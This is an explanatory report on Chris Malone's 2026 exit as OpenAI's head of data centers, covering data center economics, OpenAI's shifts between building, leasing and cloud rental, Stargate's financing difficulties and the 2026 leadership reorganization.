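# Chris Malone's departure as OpenAI's head of data centers in 2026

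## How an AI company gets its data centers, and what the head of data centers does

Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centers, left the company in August 2026. He had joined in March 2025 and held the post for about 17 months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing*.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Compute is the computing capacity, mostly AI chips in data centers, used to train and run AI models. How a head of data centers uses such a budget depends on how the company gets its capacity. It can build a data center, lease a whole one from an owner, or rent servers from a cloud company. OpenAI has pursued all three, and its preference has changed more than once.

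### What a data center contains, and why its size is in gigawatts

An AI data center starts as land that can get a lot of electricity. A substation brings in power from the grid, and diesel generators usually provide backup. The building houses rows of racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. One common Nvidia model, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 AI chips in a rack. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends around the building or onto the roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group estimates how much power a site can use by counting the cooling fans in satellite images.

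Network cables connect the racks, and their length limits how large a site can usefully get. In DCD's trade-press feature *Building OpenAI's Stargate* (2025), Keith Heyde, then OpenAI's director of physical infrastructure, said the best size for a training site was 1 to 2 gigawatts. Above that, he said, some racks are too far from the others.

The data center industry calls everything except the computing equipment "land, power and shell". NVIDIA (2026) used the phrase for a campus in Ohio where it is backing the site and also supplying the chips. The distinction matters because a building can outlast several generations of chips, and because different companies often pay for the site and the equipment.

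A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Companies measure data centers in watts because power determines how many chips can run, and floor area is a poor guide to that. Malone told DCD that racks drawing 10 kilowatts had been the norm two years earlier and that racks drawing a megawatt were not far off. Some figures count only "IT power", the power for the computing hardware. Epoch AI assumes that a whole facility needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much at its peak, mostly for cooling, and that the AI chips themselves take a little under 60% of the IT power. So a site that draws 1.4 GW may have 1 GW for its computing hardware and less than 0.6 GW for the chips. The Ohio campus has two sizes for the same reason, and NVIDIA's announcement lists both 10 GW of new power generation and 8 GW of IT capacity.

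Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked New Carlisle, an Amazon site for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as the largest operating site, with about 1,037 MW of IT power in November. OpenAI's flagship in Abilene, Texas, came third at about 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so the order at the top could easily be wrong.

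### Three arrangements

In a self-build, OpenAI designs, finances and directs the construction of a data center. The closest example is Project Camellia in Effingham County, Georgia. In *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), OpenAI said it was designing and developing the site and contracting with the utility Georgia Power for 3.2 GW, to arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032. The project is not a pure self-build, because OpenAI left the financing and operating model open and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plans a $30bn Georgia data centre*, was looking for partners to help pay for and build the site.

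In a whole-facility lease, another company finances and owns the building, and OpenAI rents all of it for years. The Ohio campus, in Pike County, will have a 20-year lease of this kind, on terms that OpenAI (2026) outlined in August. SB Energy, a developer controlled by the Japanese group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the campus. The chips are a separate purchase. The Free Press Journal reported that Nvidia had discussed financing OpenAI's chip purchases for the campus, which implies that OpenAI will buy them.

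In a cloud rental, OpenAI pays a cloud company to use servers that the company owns and runs. Abilene is the main example. According to DCD, Lancium owns the land, and the developer Crusoe leases it and puts up the buildings. The cloud company Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years and was negotiating to spend as much as $40 billion on about 400,000 Nvidia chips for it. OpenAI pays Oracle to use the servers.

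| | Self-build | Whole-facility lease | Cloud rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's example | Effingham County, Georgia | Pike County, Ohio | Abilene, Texas |
| Who finances the building | OpenAI, perhaps with partners | The landlord | The cloud company or its landlord |
| Who buys the chips | OpenAI | OpenAI | The cloud company |
| Who contracts for power | OpenAI | Usually the landlord, who passes on the cost | The cloud company or its landlord |
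| Who controls the design | OpenAI | The landlord, with the tenant's input | The cloud company and its developer |
| How soon capacity arrives | Years; from 2028 in Georgia | Soon if the building exists; from 2028 in Ohio | Soonest if the servers are already running |
| Who bears the loss if demand falls short | OpenAI | OpenAI for the length of the lease, and for its chips; the landlord or a guarantor if OpenAI cannot pay | OpenAI until the contract ends, then the cloud company |

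The row on speed is the least settled. Leasing an unbuilt campus spares the tenant the cost of construction but doesn't obviously save time. The Next Web, writing about Malone's exit, described leasing as a faster way to get capacity that somebody else has already financed. That is true of a finished building, but SB Energy has yet to build most of what OpenAI is leasing. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in Ohio in 2028, the same year the first power should reach Georgia.

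Crusoe did build quickly in Abilene, starting the first two buildings in June 2024 and having power in them by September 2025. But Crusoe had already planned the project for Oracle, and OpenAI took it over after Elon Musk's xAI dropped out of talks to use it. Getting power may take longer than construction anyway. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In Ohio, the first 800 MW can mostly use existing power infrastructure, but the rest has to wait for new power plants and transmission lines.

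For the loss row, it also matters whether OpenAI needs less compute than it expected or cannot pay. According to Dina's *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (2026), if OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first try to relet the Ohio site at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell it. Nvidia then covers the remaining shortfall, up to $105 billion, which OpenAI has agreed to repay. Dina calls this a residual value guarantee, a promise about what the buildings are worth, as distinct from a lease guarantee, in which a third party promises to make the tenant's payments. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) described the same commitment as covering conditional lease and power payments. Under either description, the guarantee isn't triggered while OpenAI remains solvent and keeps to the lease, so if OpenAI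 has merely ordered too much, it goes on paying rent for space it doesn't need.

OpenAI's expanded contract with Oracle at Abilene runs for five years, but Oracle's lease on the site runs for 15, so Oracle bears the risk after OpenAI's contract ends. If OpenAI did not renew, Oracle would have to find other uses for the very large building and its aging chips.

### A 1 GW site under each arrangement

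Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of 1 GW of IT power at $38 billion. About $26 billion is for servers and network equipment, and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility works.

Other estimates run from slightly lower to much higher. The brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt, against Nvidia's own figure of $50–60 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein suspected that Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive chips. The manufacturer Foxconn's estimate of $47 billion for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin generation, reported in Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, is consistent with that. Computing equipment accounts for about $32 billion of Foxconn's total, or 69%, based on up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each. It also makes up more than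 half of the other two estimates, at 68% for Epoch AI and 58% for Bernstein.

If OpenAI built the site itself, it and any partners would have to raise the whole $38 billion, much of it before the site earned anything. To turn this into a yearly cost, Epoch AI multiplies each part by a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the price that an owner must earn back each year to cover the purchase and the cost of financing it. The factor is 0.24 for servers, which age fast, and 0.13 for facilities. That gives roughly $6.2 billion a year for the computing equipment and $1.6 billion for the building. Electricity, staff and other running costs bring the total to $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI's model assumes the owner is a large, established US cloud company, but OpenAI would probably pay more for capital.

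Under a whole-facility lease, the landlord raises the $12 billion and OpenAI raises $26 billion for the chips. The rent would have to cover the $1.6 billion a year that the building costs its owner, plus a profit, and electricity would be extra. If OpenAI's terms in Ohio applied, it would pay nothing until the landlord had finished some of the capacity. But the landlord's lenders have to trust a tenant that is still raising money from investors to meet its commitments. Nvidia's backing is meant to reassure them and make the project cheaper to finance.

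Under a cloud rental, OpenAI does not have to raise any of the $38 billion. What it pays instead can only be roughly estimated. DCD put the expanded Oracle contract at $300 billion over five years, including 4.5 GW beyond the original Abilene site. If the money bought exactly 4.5 GW for five full years, the price would be about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, or $67 billion per gigawatt over the term, compared with some $43 billion for Epoch AI's model owner. The true rate could be lower, since the contract may include other capacity, or higher, since Oracle will deliver in stages, so I would not rely on the exact gap. But I would expect some premium, because Oracle has to earn a profit and also takes on the risk that the chips lose value quickly.

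That risk is large. In Epoch AI's model, the same site costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The $6 billion difference is nearly four times the yearly cost of the building. Who owns the chips therefore matters more to OpenAI's finances than who owns the building, and in that respect leasing a whole facility is closer to building one than to renting cloud capacity.

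The Next Web reported a cost of more than $30 billion for Georgia's 3.2 GW, which almost certainly leaves out the chips. On Epoch AI's ratios, that much grid power supports 2.3 to 2.7 GW of IT power, and the land, building and utility works alone would cost $27 billion to $32 billion. The chips would add another $60 billion or more.

### Two meanings of "leasing"

News reports use "leasing" for both renting a whole data center and renting servers from a cloud provider. In March 2026 OpenAI decided to rent more servers from cloud providers instead of building its own data centers, according to Gardizy's *OpenAI Names New Infrastructure Leaders Following Stargate Strategy Shift*. (Stargate began in January 2025 as a data center venture with partners and later became OpenAI's name for its whole computing program.) Wang's *OpenAI shifts from building data centers to leasing cloud capacity* called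 this leasing. In August, Deutscher's (2026) *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* used the word for a whole-facility lease.

Reports of Malone's exit a week later used the August meaning. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* referred to a revival of plans to lease "entire facilities", and The Next Web used much the same words. In March, OpenAI was leaving both the building and the chips to cloud companies. Under a whole-facility lease, it leaves only the building to others, so the August plans partly reversed the March decision, although the headlines from the two months could easily be read as one steady retreat from building.

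Some reports are ambiguous. w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026) contrasted the Georgia project with "leasing capacity from a third-party operator", a phrase that could describe either arrangement.

### The tasks of the job

The work includes choosing among these arrangements. Heyde told DCD that deciding which data centers to develop in-house and which to share with partners was "the core art behind the science".

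A self-build involves the most tasks. The first is finding land where a utility can deliver enough power by a known date, high-capacity fiber is available, and the neighbors will accept the project. Heyde complained that utilities, developers and builders meant different things when they said power was available. The next task is designing the site. Heyde's team planned its training sites for 99.9% uptime, where a cloud site might aim for 99.999%. That allows almost nine hours of outage a year instead of about five minutes, and accepting the longer outage allows a simpler power system and a wider choice of sites.

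Malone also told DCD that when thousands of chips work in step, their demand for power rises and falls together, and that data centers cannot leave utilities to absorb the swings. He wanted to smooth demand with batteries and with capacitors close to the chips, rather than by slowing the chips down. He expected a shortage of skilled construction workers to be the next bottleneck after power, and wanted larger components that factories could assemble in advance.

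The Next Web argued that the job had shifted from property to power during Malone's tenure, citing OpenAI's August 2026 advertisement for a power trading lead. Trading electricity may well have been new, but Malone was already talking about grid connections, on-site generation and power swings in 2025, so power was hardly a late addition to the job.

When a company leases a whole facility, the landlord takes on much of the land, utility and construction work. The tenant's head of data centers chooses the landlord, negotiates what the building must be able to do, and checks that construction stays on schedule. Timing becomes a large part of the job because racks, which cost several million dollars each, lose value if the hall isn't ready for them, and OpenAI owes rent on a finished hall even if the racks haven't arrived. OpenAI also kept a technical role in Ohio, where it is working with Nvidia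 on design, testing and commissioning.

Cloud rental leaves an AI company the least to do on site, but some work remains. Heyde made regular trips to Abilene, where his main concern by then was getting the racks ready. At another Texas site, which the cloud company CoreWeave leases from its owner, OpenAI dealt only with CoreWeave. More of the work is forecasting which chips OpenAI's products will need and where, which a separate compute planning team at OpenAI handled. When OpenAI turned toward cloud rental in March 2026, Gardizy reported, it divided its computing effort into three groups: technical design, commercial partnerships, and management of the facilities in use. None of the groups had construction as its main task.

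## January to December 2025: Stargate begins and Malone is hired

On January 21, 2025, about two months before Malone joined, OpenAI and SoftBank announced Stargate, a new company to build data centers for OpenAI in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), Stargate intended to invest $500 billion over four years and to start deploying $100 billion immediately. The first equity came from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, was to be chairman.

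The partners presented the plan at the White House beside President Trump, but the US government was not among the funders. Some people took Stargate for a public program. A press release about the Abilene site from the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), called it a "federal government initiative".

The January announcement did not give Stargate's size in gigawatts. The 10 GW figure now usually quoted comes from a joint release eight months later, in which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank referred to a "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment we announced in January" (SoftBank, 2025). That works out at $50 billion per gigawatt, enough to cover the chips as well as the buildings.

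Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI invited proposals for land and power, and asked architecture and engineering firms to apply for site design work. It evidently meant to develop sites itself rather than only rent servers, so it needed someone who knew how to design them.

### Malone's career

Malone studied mechanical engineering at Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia and then at MIT. The Org's *Chris Malone* lists a first job at Hewlett-Packard from 1997 to 2007. Malone was a system architect there and worked on cooling for business servers. Malone worked at Google from 2008 to 2020, rising to distinguished engineer (a senior technical rank) and senior director, and then spent nearly five years at Meta, again as a distinguished engineer, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *OpenAI's Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes*. Malone joined OpenAI in March 2025.

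Malone's best-known work is from his years at Hewlett-Packard. In 2006 he and another engineer, Christian Belady, proposed power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a facility draws divided by the power its computing equipment uses. A perfect score is 1, and a site that draws 1.4 GW to run 1 GW of computing hardware has a PUE of 1.4. In *Christian Belady's history of PUE* (2009), Belady recalled presenting the measure at a symposium in April 2006 and publishing a paper on it with Malone later that year. PUE became the industry's de facto measure of energy efficiency, partly because it is easy to calculate, as Data Center Dynamics' *Is PUE too long in the tooth* noted.

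At Google, Malone worked on lowering PUE. Miller (2011) reported in *Google* that Malone told a conference that operators could get below 1.6 with off-the-shelf technology. Google's own data centers had a collective PUE of 1.16. Malone's example was five Google networking centers with PUEs of 2.2 to 2.4. Google spent $20,000 to study the airflow, rearrange floor tiles, hang vinyl curtains between hot and cold air, and let the temperature rise to 27°C. The PUEs fell to between 1.5 and 1.6, so the power used for anything other than computing fell by half or more.

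Malone's later work was on a larger scale but is harder to assess, because the sources are profiles, which are a better guide to what someone worked on than to how much credit they deserve. A biography from Malone's time at Meta, also on The Org, says Malone led several generations of Google designs that the company deployed "at the gigawatt scale". Data Centre Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026) adds that Malone drove Meta's shift to data centers designed mainly for AI, and credits Malone with more than 200 patents.

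Google and Meta could pay for the data centers Malone designed, but OpenAI needed outside money for a program of this size. Its revenue was reportedly about $13 billion a year by late 2025, and its ability to borrow mattered more that year than its engineering.

### Two data center teams under Greg Brockman

At first, OpenAI had two data center teams. Malone ran one and Peter Hoeschele ran the other, and both reported to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and cofounder. OpenAI organized the teams by project, so people worked on a particular site or deal rather than in a functional department such as design.

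It isn't clear where the work of Hoeschele's team stopped and that of Malone's began. Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, called Hoeschele the head of the Stargate team. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI executive Peter Hoeschele leaves the company* (2026) described him as an original member of that team and its purpose as helping OpenAI build and operate its own data centers. Data Centre Magazine described Malone's job in much the same way, as the "design, construction and operation" of OpenAI's infrastructure. In public, Hoeschele tended to talk about deals and Malone about engineering, which suggests a rough division of labor, but the descriptions of their jobs overlapped.

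Brockman was closely involved in both. After a sabbatical from August to November 2024, Brockman set up a group called Scaling to make sure OpenAI had enough compute and used it well. By July 2025 Brockman had recruited several senior engineers from rivals, including Spas Lazarov, a former director of data center engineering at Apple, and Uday Ruddarraju, who had run infrastructure engineering at xAI and would take over all of OpenAI's computing in October 2026. Brockman also negotiated the largest chip deals in person. A former employee told Goldman that when something moved too slowly, Brockman would take it over and work around people if necessary. This is one unnamed person's view, but it suggests neither head of a data center team had the final say on the biggest decisions.

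### The sites announced in 2025

The Abilene campus was under construction before Stargate existed. In October 2024, Crusoe formed a $3.4 billion joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment adviser Primary Digital Infrastructure to put up the first two buildings, with 206 MW of capacity. JPMorgan Chase provided a $2.3 billion construction loan, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project*.

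In May 2025 Crusoe (2025) announced a second phase with the same partners. Six more buildings would bring the campus to 1.2 GW and the joint venture to $15 billion. CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project* reported another JPMorgan-led construction loan, for $7.1 billion. This brought bank lending to $9.4 billion, a little over 60% of the cost, against buildings that Oracle, not OpenAI, had agreed to rent. Oracle began delivering Nvidia racks in June, and by September OpenAI was using them for early training runs and serving its models.

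In July, OpenAI reached an agreement with Oracle for another 4.5 GW of capacity. The chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the deal would probably take OpenAI past the $500 billion commitment, according to Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025). He also wrote that OpenAI's demand for compute was starting to strain the supply chain.

On September 23, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more sites, chosen from over 300 proposals in more than 30 states. Oracle would develop sites in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwest location later identified as Port Washington, Wisconsin. SoftBank and OpenAI would together develop sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. The companies said Abilene, the five new sites and some projects with CoreWeave totaled nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400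 billion of investment over three years.

The figures in the release don't quite add up. It gave more than 5.5 GW for the three Oracle sites and a possible 600 MW extension at Abilene (which OpenAI later dropped), and 1.5 GW for the two SoftBank sites. That comes to more than 7 GW without the 1.2 GW under construction in Abilene. The companies may have left some optional capacity out of the total, or mixed IT power with the power of whole facilities.

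The table uses sizes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which estimated total facility power for each site in April 2026.

| Site | Size | Who builds it | Who owns and finances the buildings | Who was to own the computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Crusoe | Crusoe, Blue Owl funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure, with $9.4 billion of loans | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Vantage | Vantage, with equity from DigitalBridge and Silver Lake and about $23 billion of loans | Oracle |
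| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | STACK Infrastructure | STACK, with equity from Blue Owl funds and a loan of about $18 billion | Oracle |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Vantage | Vantage, with about $15 billion of loans | Oracle |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | SB Energy | SB Energy, with money from SoftBank and OpenAI | SoftBank |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | SoftBank | SoftBank | SoftBank |

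Specialist developers built the campuses for Oracle. STACK Infrastructure (2025) said it would deliver the New Mexico site as part of Oracle's 4.5 GW commitment. An Oracle executive later called Oracle the campus's tenant (Pitcock, 2026, *Oracle Advances American AI Innovation and Local Economic Prosperity in New Mexico*). About 20 banks provided the $18 billion loan for the site, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025).

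In September, Bloomberg's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025) reported a debt package for Vantage's two campuses. By late October, the banks had split it into loans of $23.25 billion and $14.75 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CREDIT DAYBOOK AMERICAS* (2025). The larger loan seems to be for the Texas campus, which Data Center Frontier's *Vantage Data Centers Pours $15B Into Wisconsin AI Campus* described as a $25 billion development. If so, the banks were ready to lend more than 90% of the campus's cost.

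The entries for Milam County and Lordstown are less certain. Epoch AI relied on announcements from 2025 when it said SoftBank would own the hardware at both sites, and the terms for Milam County changed in January 2026. The Lordstown site is mainly an AI server factory that SoftBank runs with Foxconn, and satellite images from early 2026 still showed no large data center under construction.

In late October OpenAI added a seventh US site, in Saline Township, Michigan. Related Digital is developing the site, which has an estimated capacity of 1.4 GW, and Oracle was again to own the hardware. By the end of the year OpenAI had plans for more than 9 GW at seven sites, none of which it had built or financed on its own.

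### Why OpenAI did not build its own data centers

After the January announcement, OpenAI employees toured the country looking for sites with 800 MW to 1.2 GW of power, much of it due in 2026 and 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*, which summarizes reporting by The Information, a technology news site. Executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would build data centers and lease them to OpenAI. Some wanted to use it only to raise money for chips and infrastructure, but neither idea went ahead.

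The main obstacle was the cost of borrowing. OpenAI found that it would have to pay a large premium to raise the money on its own, while lenders offered better terms if a more creditworthy company, such as Oracle, signed the lease. A 1 GW site costs $12 billion without its computing equipment, so each extra percentage point of interest would have added $120 million a year. The 4.5 GW deal with Oracle avoided that premium, and the two companies reportedly agreed to share any cost overruns and savings.

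The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls* gives a harsher version, in which lenders wouldn't back the projects at all because OpenAI was losing a lot of money and had not proved its business model. The difference matters because OpenAI could have chosen to pay a high rate but could not have borrowed from banks that refused. Both articles rely on The Information and its unnamed sources, so neither independently confirms the other. Banks were willing to finance AI data centers. They had provided or lined up about $65 billion for the four campuses in the table where Oracle was the customer, so their objection must have been mostly to OpenAI as a borrower.

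A guarantor with better credit might have solved the problem. In November 2025, Goldman mentioned reports that Nvidia had discussed guaranteeing loans for data centers that OpenAI would build itself. Nvidia later provided backing in Ohio, but for a leased campus.

The venture's structure was a second obstacle. In January the partners had made SoftBank responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, which left unclear who would own the buildings and who would decide when the two disagreed. Oracle, OpenAI and SoftBank later argued about leadership, structure and financial responsibility, according to Chen in *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*. More than a year after the announcement, the venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers, The Decoder reported.

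OpenAI hoped to build the Milam County site itself, its first such project, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. OpenAI's team flew to Japan several times in September and October 2025 to negotiate with Son, in sessions that reportedly lasted hours. The companies announced a compromise on January 9, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), SoftBank's law firm, each company invested $500 million in SoftBank's SB Energy, and OpenAI leased 1.2 GW of capacity at the campus, which SB Energy would build and operate.

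Although OpenAI had given up owning the building, it got control of the design, which Tom's Hardware said covered the cooling, the power systems, the racks and how the chips are grouped and connected. Tenants don't usually get that much say. OpenAI also kept the part of the work that best matched Malone's experience.

GMT8 Press also blamed financing and the structure of the venture for the failure of the self-build plan, and said the decision to abandon it was made in 2025. The switch to cloud rental in March 2026 was therefore probably the formal end of a plan that had already failed.

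In their September release, by contrast, the companies said they were "ahead of schedule" and on a clear path to securing the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of 2025. Both accounts can be true. The companies were counting planned capacity, which had grown fast, while The Information's sources were talking about the joint company from January, which had built nothing.

The September release also broadened the name "Stargate" to mean OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which covered any site where OpenAI would get compute, whoever built it. OpenAI later called it an umbrella term, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. OpenAI presented the Milam County deal as a new model rather than a retreat, combining its own "first-party data center design" with SB Energy's construction expertise. That description was fair,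 but it left out that OpenAI had wanted to own the site.

### Sachin Katti's hiring

On November 10, 2025, Intel announced that Sachin Katti, its chief technology and AI officer, was leaving after less than a year in the role. Brockman wrote on social media that Katti would work on "designing and building our compute infrastructure" at OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Intel AI Chief Leaves for OpenAI After Less Than a Year* (2025). Katti had spent much of his career in academia before joining Intel a little over four years earlier, Bloomberg reported in *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI's Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (2026).

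By then OpenAI had plans for far more chips than it had room for. In September and October it had announced 10 GW of Nvidia systems, 6 GW of AMD chips and 10 GW of chips of its own design, to be made with Broadcom. The three plans totaled 26 GW, nearly four times the capacity of the sites in the September release, though the Nvidia plan was only a letter of intent and the Broadcom one a term sheet.

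Katti took charge of choosing chips and of the overall compute plan. Tom's Hardware reported that the job also included developing data center designs that OpenAI would own, so that future deals would start from OpenAI's hardware requirements even when another company owned the building. Malone had been designing data centers for years, so Katti's role overlapped with Malone's from the start.

OpenAI also reassigned several executives from Brockman to Katti, including Hoeschele, who received a new title covering "industrial compute" and partnerships. Malone, the head of data centers, now reported to Katti too, which put him one step further from Brockman less than a year after joining.

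## January to July 2026: the job is divided

By the start of 2026, OpenAI had almost given up on building its own data centers. In February, The Information reported a running joke in the industry, and even within OpenAI, that Stargate was more a "vibe" than a master plan. Over the following months OpenAI split the work of its head of data centers among several people, beginning with a reorganization in March. News of the reorganization came ten days after reports that OpenAI had turned down extra capacity at its flagship site in Abilene.

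### The Abilene expansion

The possible 600 MW extension mentioned in the September 2025 announcement would have brought the Abilene campus to about 1.8 GW, presumably rented from Oracle as cloud capacity like the existing buildings.

On March 6, 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped the extension after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Three days later, The Information reported that OpenAI had declined the capacity several weeks earlier, so probably in February. Oracle continued planning the extension for a different AI customer before it also dropped the plan.

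The financing problem may have been Oracle's as much as OpenAI's. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 600 MW would have cost up to $23 billion, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment that Oracle would have had to buy. Oracle already had more than $100 billion of debt for its Stargate commitments and was spending more cash than it took in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*.

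The Information gave timing as the "real reason." Power for the extension was about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. Tom's Hardware put Rubin's cost per token (a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes) at about a tenth of that of the Blackwell chips already in Abilene. It argued that OpenAI would have been paying for outdated hardware before the buildings opened.

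That argument works only if the deal tied OpenAI to Blackwell, because a hall finished in 2027 could have taken Rubin chips instead. The delay itself is a better explanation. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*, OpenAI wanted its first gigawatt of Rubin systems in the second half of 2026. The extension would have come too late for that.

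Tom's Hardware also mentioned a winter storm that disrupted the liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for days. But according to a source in *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports* (Babu and Singh, 2026), only two of the eight buildings were running in early March, so "several" seems too high unless it includes buildings that Crusoe was still fitting out. An outage of a few days also seems a weak reason to turn down years of capacity, especially since OpenAI kept the rest of the campus.

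Sachin Katti, who ran OpenAI's compute plan, gave the company's explanation on social media. OpenAI had "considered expanding it further", he wrote, but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He said OpenAI had more than half a dozen sites under development, including one in Wisconsin where the first steel beams had just gone up. Babu and Singh's source likewise said that another campus already under construction would supply the 600 MW. Neither account gives a reason for the move, so both are compatible with any of the reported reasons. They are also hard to check because neither Katti nor the source said which site would grow.

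On March 9 Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" and said it had completed the leasing for its wider 4.5 GW agreement with OpenAI, but it did not say whether the Abilene extension was still going ahead. The Bloomberg journalist Ed Ludlow replied that it was not, and that the wider agreement was on track. Oracle had reason to be defensive, because shareholders were suing it over what it had disclosed about its data centers. A screenshot of a LinkedIn post, supposedly by an insider, also circulated, but the post was fake.

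Crusoe now needed another tenant. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta about a lease. Nvidia wanted to keep a future tenant from installing chips from its rival AMD. Microsoft took the project instead. Crusoe (2026) announced on March 27 that it would put up two buildings for Microsoft next to the existing campus, with a 900 MW on-site power plant, and expected to power up the first building in mid-2027.

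Crusoe called this a new campus, but the Associated Press article *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) treated it as the project OpenAI had declined. It is at least similar in size, with two buildings of 336 MW of IT power each, or 672 MW in total, compared with OpenAI's 600 MW. The opening date also fits The Information's account that power was about a year away.

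Microsoft was willing to wait for the power, so there was probably nothing badly wrong with the site. OpenAI's objections must have come from its own schedule or its terms with Oracle. The amount of power at stake was also modest, less than 7% of the 9 GW or more that OpenAI had planned at its US sites.

Katti explained the decision to the public, although Malone was the head of data centers and this was the year's most closely watched decision about one. That made sense if the decision depended on which chips would be available and when, because choosing chips had been part of Katti's job since he arrived.

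### The March reorganization

On March 16, The Information reported that OpenAI had appointed new leaders for Stargate after its turn to cloud rental. Its sources were two people familiar with the changes. Katti was in charge of the whole effort, which had three groups:

- Technical design of the data centers OpenAI uses, under Malone and Adrian Caulfield jointly
- Commercial partnerships with cloud companies and chip makers, under Peter Hoeschele, who had run the other data center team in 2025
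- Management of the facilities in use, under Nick Saddock, who replaced Keith Heyde

The Information reported the three groups. Their leaders' names come from a retelling of that article on the brokerage Tiger Brokers' site, so they are less certain, particularly Caulfield's and Saddock's. The change around Heyde is better supported, because The Deep Dive reported that Heyde, a vocal supporter of building in-house, had left quietly before the restructuring.

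Malone probably lost less than the March chart suggests. Data Centre Magazine described his job as design, construction and operation, and the chart left him with half of one of those three tasks. But Heyde made the regular trips to Abilene in 2025, so Saddock seems to have inherited Heyde's work more than Malone's. OpenAI had also not yet built a data center of its own, so the building program Malone lost was still only a prospect.

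Two losses are clearer. Malone now had to share control of design, and he reported to Katti instead of Brockman. TechRadar, citing the Wall Street Journal, presented the new reporting line as a sign that the exit had been coming for "weeks". But The Deep Dive's account implies that the change came with the March reorganization, about five months before Malone left.

Malone kept the title of head of data centers and the half of the job he knew best, which was design. Design still mattered at sites such as Milam County, where OpenAI had kept control of it, although Katti's job also covered data center designs.

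The new structure suited a company that rents servers, which has to specify what it needs, negotiate with suppliers and look after its equipment in other companies' buildings. OpenAI now had a group for each of these tasks. The design group had the most work to lose from the change of strategy, because cloud companies normally design their own data centers. If OpenAI had switched entirely to cloud rental, Malone's group might have had little to do beyond writing requirements.

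Katti gave a reason for flexibility in an interview with Bloomberg, which The Deep Dive quoted. He said construction is "a three-year cycle", but "our needs are changing every three months". A company that builds its own data centers has to guess what it will need when they open. A cloud company has to guess too, but it can move capacity between customers if one of them changes its plans. The disadvantage for OpenAI was that it was renting some of its capacity from competitors, Amazon and Google, which sell AI services to the same businesses.

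OpenAI did not publicly say that it reorganized because it had chosen to rent cloud capacity. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Reshuffles Leadership Amid Data Center Strategy Reset* (Oladimeji, 2026), Katti praised the team's "powerful ecosystem across clouds, chips, and infrastructure" and did not mention giving up on construction. In August an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had reorganized earlier in the year "to support the scale and pace of our work", according to Outlook Business.

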